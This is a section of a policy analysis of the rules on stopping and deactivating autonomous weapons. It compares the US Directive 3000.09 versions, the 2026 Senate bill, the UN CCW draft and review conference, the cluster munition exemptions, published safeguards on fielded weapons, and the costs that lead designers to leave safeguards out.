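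The argument about testing has weakened since 2013, because an army can now develop much of the necessary software in simulation, and a weapon that waits for approval already uses nearly every function an autonomous one needs. The answer about records is stronger, but it depends on the state registering all its weapons and keeping the recorders installed. A government fighting for survival might choose to operate without records and explain their absence later.

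Inspectors could check a shutdown system by comparing a hash of the stop logic installed in a weapon with a hash of the version that testers approved. This would reveal a change made before the inspection but not one made afterwards. Designers could make later changes slower and easier to detect by storing the stop logic in a chip that nobody can rewrite without breaking a seal.

Loitering munitions are the hardest case for the proposal, because they destroy their recorders. The console's record would survive and show that an operator had selected a target, but not that the munition attacked the same one. The munition could transmit its log just before impact if the link still worked. If jamming had cut the link, inspectors would have no log to show whether the munition had followed its orders or chosen its own target.

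## What the rules require and what fielded weapons carry

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each state largely sets its own rules for stopping them. The most detailed public rules, those of the United States, regulate testing and approval closely but leave designers almost free to choose the sensors and stop functions.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate any deployed AI system that behaves in unintended ways. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions off and reliable information about the weapon's status.

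A weapon that has lost its link may keep attacking as long as it stays within its time and area limits. When it reaches either limit, it must end the engagement by itself because it cannot contact an operator. It uses its own position estimate to determine whether it is within the area, so false GPS signals can defeat the area limit just as they can defeat a geofence.

The directive requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to judge each autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It sets no minimum number of sensors or maximum failure rate, and it does not mention geofences or self-destruction. It does require the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the first version of the directive in 2012, welcomes this in *DoD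 Autonomous Weapons Policy* as a step towards settling how safe such a weapon must be.

Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles. A Patriot battery guarding an air base would normally be exempt, even though Patriot's errors in 2003 are among the best-documented failures of any such weapon. Exempt weapons must still meet the provisions on testing and stopping them.

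The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre points out that the 2012 text required the responsible officials to request a waiver together, whereas any one of them can now request it alone. Under a waiver, the weapon must still end an overdue engagement, but no senior official has to confirm that it can.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

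The 2012 version required a limit on time but not on area. Scharre reads the new wording as a ban on fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, but now only has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer phrase is more accurate, since tests alone cannot rule out failure.

The most relevant deletion concerns lost communications. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this requirement and mentions degraded communications only once, in a list of possible causes of failure.

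Despite the deletion, a drone that picks new targets after losing its link is still an autonomous weapon by definition, and the 2023 text makes clear that a single autonomous mode rules out the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Even in 2012, a military service could have sought approval for such a drone as an autonomous weapon. But engineers and reviewers now decide what a weapon must do when its link fails, which the old clause specified.

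Scharre also notes that the 2012 text exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if operators were on site, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered weapons that operators supervise remotely over a network, so the military can now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without that review.

Remote operators cannot shut the weapon down by hand if jamming cuts the link. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is also broader than the one for crewed ships, because it isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. That seems backwards, because needlessly stopping the weapon on an uncrewed ship puts only equipment at risk.

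### The overdue revision and the Senate's bill

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays the *Washington Post*. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. In July, Just Security argued for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

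Congress may write some of these rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out what the draft would require of autonomous weapons:

- supervision by human operators, who receive adequate monitoring data
- a way to intervene or terminate
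- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The committee uses "fail-safe" more narrowly than engineers do. Manual control is a safe state only if someone is present or in contact to take over. For a drone out of contact, a useful fail-safe would withhold the attack, but the provisions, as the Arms Control Association describes them, do not specify this.

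The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most valuable provision, because near misses are far more common than accidents and kill nobody. South Africa might have inspected its anti-aircraft guns before the Lohatla accident if it had known that a pin had already failed on a similar gun abroad.

Much of the text comes from a Democratic bill that the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill containing the committee's provisions was still before Congress in early December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering including stricter chip export controls, so the provisions could still change or be dropped.

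The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, after a staff cut in 2025. If both plans went ahead, the office would have more weapons to assess, and ones that are harder to assess, so it would probably have to rely more on tests that the programmes ran themselves.

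### The United Nations draft

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the mine rules, has a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). Under the group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that such weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

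The words "and/or" make this a weak provision. A remote switch that any jammer can block would satisfy it, and so would a self-destruct mechanism with no remote switch. The draft also doesn't define the mechanisms. If self-deactivation has the same meaning as it does for mines, a drone whose only battery runs out after 40 minutes would arguably comply without any added safeguard. Unlike the mine rules, the draft doesn't set maximum failure rates.

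Other parts of the draft are more useful. Under them, states should limit which types of target a weapon may attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. A cap on the number of attacks limits the harm even when every sensor is wrong. The weapon should also be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, a rule that would stop a drone from widening its own search area.

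| Subject | US directive, 2012 | US directive, 2023 | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the mission | Time | Time and area | Target types, time, area and number of attacks |
| Operator's stop | Clear procedures for switching functions off | The same, and a way to deactivate AI that misbehaves | Timely deactivation, or an on-board mechanism instead |
| On-board stop | End the engagement or ask the operator if the time limit cannot be met | The same for time and area | Self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, or timely deactivation instead |
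| Lost link | No new targets for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles | No rule | No rule |
| Several sensors | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Force | Internal American policy, partly open to waiver | The same | None |

By July 2026 the group had turned its draft into a report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the July text as a basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC particularly wanted to keep the requirements that weapons identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably, and that they be tested in realistic and varied conditions.

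The ICRC also asked for the restrictions it had recommended in 2021, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The July draft lacked the ban and had dropped the limit. The ICRC illustrates the limit with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon could strike the bus after it had regained its protection from attack.

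AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text in early September. According to the *Washington Post*, American and Russian diplomats had forced large changes in a closed meeting on the last day. Xinhua's account of the *Post* report says the main deletions included a requirement that weapons operate predictably and reliably, and a reference to ethical considerations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that humans would no longer have to review targets selected by AI.

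The *Post* relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. The reported deletions do not include the clause on deactivation and self-destruction, although the list may be incomplete. The Pentagon's own directive commits it to AI that is reliable and tested throughout its life cycle, so the United States seems to object less to such duties than to accepting them internationally.

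### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in the third week of November to decide what to do with the text. They work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the final days. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part of that proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

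JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group has a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. A binding rule on shutdown is therefore unlikely to come from this forum before the end of 2028, and even then either the United States or Russia could block it.

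The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Turkey took a similar position in September, saying that references to human control create no new legal standard and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument, according to a UN transcript. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

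Switzerland, which presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It wants to ban only the autonomous weapons it considers most unacceptable. Løvold, who favours binding rules, concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue those rules elsewhere.

The Russian argument has some merit. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a new treaty that only restated this would add little. But the general prohibition does not specify what a drone must do after five minutes without a link, or how large a position error it may tolerate near a town. Under existing law, each government decides those questions for itself.

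### A treaty that already requires two ways of going dead

States have agreed on such details in at least one treaty now in force, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. It bans shells and bombs that scatter explosive submunitions, but exempts a small class that finds its own targets. An exempt munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and built to detect and engage a single target. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

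Two artillery shells meet this description, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, and Ukraine has fired both. Each shell releases two submunitions, which descend over an area of a few hectares and search for armoured vehicles. SMArt combines radar with infrared sensors, and BONUS combines infrared sensors with a laser that measures the object's profile. Both weapons fit two kinds of sensor, a tight limit on area and time, and two ways of becoming harmless into a shell that has to survive being fired from a gun. Their makers advertise high reliability, but the M85's failure rate in Lebanon was about ten times the advertised one, which is a reason to wait for field surveys before accepting the claim.

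The American CBU-105 bomb is a closer comparison, because people outside its manufacturer, Textron, have examined its use. It releases 40 small warheads that search for vehicles with infrared and laser sensors, destroy themselves if they find none, and have a backup that deactivates them. Textron claimed a reliability of more than 99 per cent. Human Rights Watch investigated the bomb's use by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen in 2015 and found warheads that had failed to separate from their carriers or to explode. Its investigators could not calculate a failure rate. A warhead that never leaves its carrier cannot self-destruct as intended, much like the M85 bomblets that never armed.

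### What is known about weapons in use

Most public information about a particular weapon's safeguards comes from its manufacturer, its owner or its enemy, and each has reasons to describe the weapon selectively. The table lists the main published claims for five weapons, including two discussed earlier.

| Weapon | Sensors for finding targets | Stop functions | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radio receiver | Breaks off if the radar goes silent | Manufacturer |
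| Harop | Daylight and infrared cameras | Operator can abort the attack | Manufacturer |
| Brimstone, original version | Radar | Attacks only inside a set area; self-destructs if it finds no target there | Manufacturer and Royal Air Force |
| BONUS | Infrared sensors and laser | Self-destruction and self-deactivation | Manufacturer |
| V2U | Camera | Not publicly known | Ukrainian military intelligence |

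Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, had an area limit and a self-destruct function long before the current debate. Its radar could find vehicles by itself, but the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to identify each target. The Royal Air Force therefore bought a version that could also follow a laser pointed by the crew, which let them choose the target.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported that the Russian V2U drone carries a camera, an onboard computer for AI and a single GPS receiver. It concluded that the drone probably navigates mainly by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. If so, navigation and classification both depend on one camera. Smoke, darkness or snow could then make the drone lose its way and misclassify targets at the same time, a common-cause failure that a second GPS receiver would not prevent.

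The agency had an obvious interest in portraying the drone as dangerous, but wreckage is good evidence of which sensors a weapon carried, though much poorer evidence of how its software behaves. An investigator can't tell from a camera and a processor whether the drone holds fire when its target classification is uncertain, or what it does at the edge of its search area. Russia has not published the V2U's rules, and there is no reliable evidence that it has a stop function, but outsiders can't rule one out.

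European manufacturers' statements are more reassuring but no easier to check. The German company Helsing advertises that its HX-2 drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data link, and promises that a person stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Both claims can be true if the operator approves a target before the link fails. But an operator who is only "on the loop" supervises and can step in, which requires a working link when something goes wrong. A buyer should ask Helsing which decisions count as critical and what the drone does if the link fails before approval.

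In a Swedish test in September 2026, a human drew the target area. This is sensible because people can know more about where civilians live and where friendly troops are than a drone's camera can show. A drawn area also implements two of the limits in the UN draft, a defined perimeter and a restricted geographical scope. How much protection it gives depends on how accurately the weapon determines its own position, and on whether anything inside the area could be mistaken for a target. A person who draws the area an hour before the attack also cannot see who has crossed its boundary since.

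### Why designers leave safeguards out

An extra sensor raises the price of the cheapest weapons proportionally the most. Small attack drones in Ukraine often cost about $500, and a small lidar sold for robots costs several hundred dollars, so adding one could nearly double the price. The same lidar would add about 1 per cent to the price of a $50,000 loitering munition. The Pentagon also wants large numbers of cheap weapons. The mission of a new command, due to begin operating by October 2027, includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapons used against them (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

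Weight is nearly as important. The power a drone needs to hover grows roughly as its weight to the power of 1.5, so for the same battery

flight time ∝ 1 / weight^1.5

Suppose a two-kilogram drone can hover for 20 minutes. Adding 300 grams of sensors and wiring raises its weight by 15 per cent and cuts its flight time to about 16 minutes. The sensors' power draw matters much less. If hovering takes 300 watts, a seven-watt lidar shortens the flight by only about another 20 seconds.

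Small, cheap lidar units have a range of only about 40 to 70 metres, which a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers in about a second, so they are of little use for examining a distant vehicle. Their laser pulses can also reveal the drone to a suitable detector. Radio links reveal more, because the enemy can locate the operators of a station that sends a permission signal every second. In Ukraine both sides hunt drone crews by their transmissions, so a permission signal that protects bystanders may put the crew at risk.

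Jamming makes the link less useful even to an army willing to pay for it. Some crews in Ukraine get around this with drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which a jammer cannot affect. The operator keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, and so can still stop an attack. But the fibre can snag or break, and a spool long enough for ten kilometres weighs about a kilogram. Extra weight also discourages designers from adding sensors.

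These costs differ between the two kinds of safeguard. The following table uses invented figures for an army with $500,000 to spend on small drones. The basic drone hits its target on 30 per cent of missions and causes an unintended engagement on 2 per cent. A stop function adds $20 per drone, stops 3 per cent of sound missions and prevents half of the unintended engagements. Better navigation adds $100 per drone, raises the hit rate to 40 per cent and lowers the rate of unintended engagements to 1.5 per cent.

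| Version | Price | Drones bought | Targets hit | Unintended engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $500 | 1,000 | 300 | 20 |
| With stop function | $520 | 961 | 280 | 10 |
| With better navigation | $600 | 833 | 333 | 12 |

The army would buy the better navigation because it hits more targets for the same money. The stop function means 20 fewer hits and mostly benefits other people. This probably explains why makers advertise resistance to jamming much more often than stop functions. Armies will pay for redundant navigation once jamming makes their weapons miss, but a government that wants reliable stop functions may have to require them.

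### Sound economy or recklessness

Supporters of simple weapons can cite a 2025 estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank. She put the hit rate at 70 to 80 per cent for drones that guide themselves over the last stretch, and 10 to 20 per cent for drones that a pilot must steer through jamming. The figures come from people in the field, not controlled trials, and they don't show what happens to the drones that miss. But if the gain is anywhere near that large, an army that refused it on principle would lose soldiers as a result.

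They can also compare the drone with the artillery it replaces. Gunners cannot recall a shell, and it has no sensor that might detect an ambulance. A small drone flies for perhaps 20 minutes, carries a small charge and usually searches a strip of land where most vehicles are military. If it attacks only tanks within that strip, it may do less harm than a barrage, even with a crude classifier. Requiring such a drone to have the safeguards of a space rocket could push armies back to less discriminate weapons.

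Critics reply that this comparison understates the risk from drones. A shell lands near where the gunners aimed it, while an autonomous drone that has navigated to the wrong place can search for a target there. United Nations monitors have recorded hundreds of civilian deaths from short-range drones in Ukraine. People steered most of those drones, but the deaths show that there are civilians within reach near the front. Russia and Ukraine also use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that identifies the model correctly may still select a vehicle from its own side.

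The case for a simple design is strongest for a short flight over a small, mostly military area, and it weakens as range and endurance increase. A drone that searches for hours far behind the front passes more civilians, and its position estimate has more time to drift. It is also usually larger and more expensive, so price and weight are weaker reasons to omit a second kind of sensor or an independent stop circuit.

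Some safeguards cost almost nothing even on a $500 drone. A time limit needs only a clock. A list of permitted target types, a cap on the number of attacks and a rule to hold fire when the evidence is weak need only software. Confining attacks to a target area requires a position estimate, which the drone already has, and also protects the army's own troops. Cost is a reasonable argument for leaving out lidar, but hardly for leaving out these safeguards. An army's remaining objections would be that needless stops lose missions and that testing the limits takes work, but the same UN draft that leaves the choice of shutdown open calls for that testing anyway.
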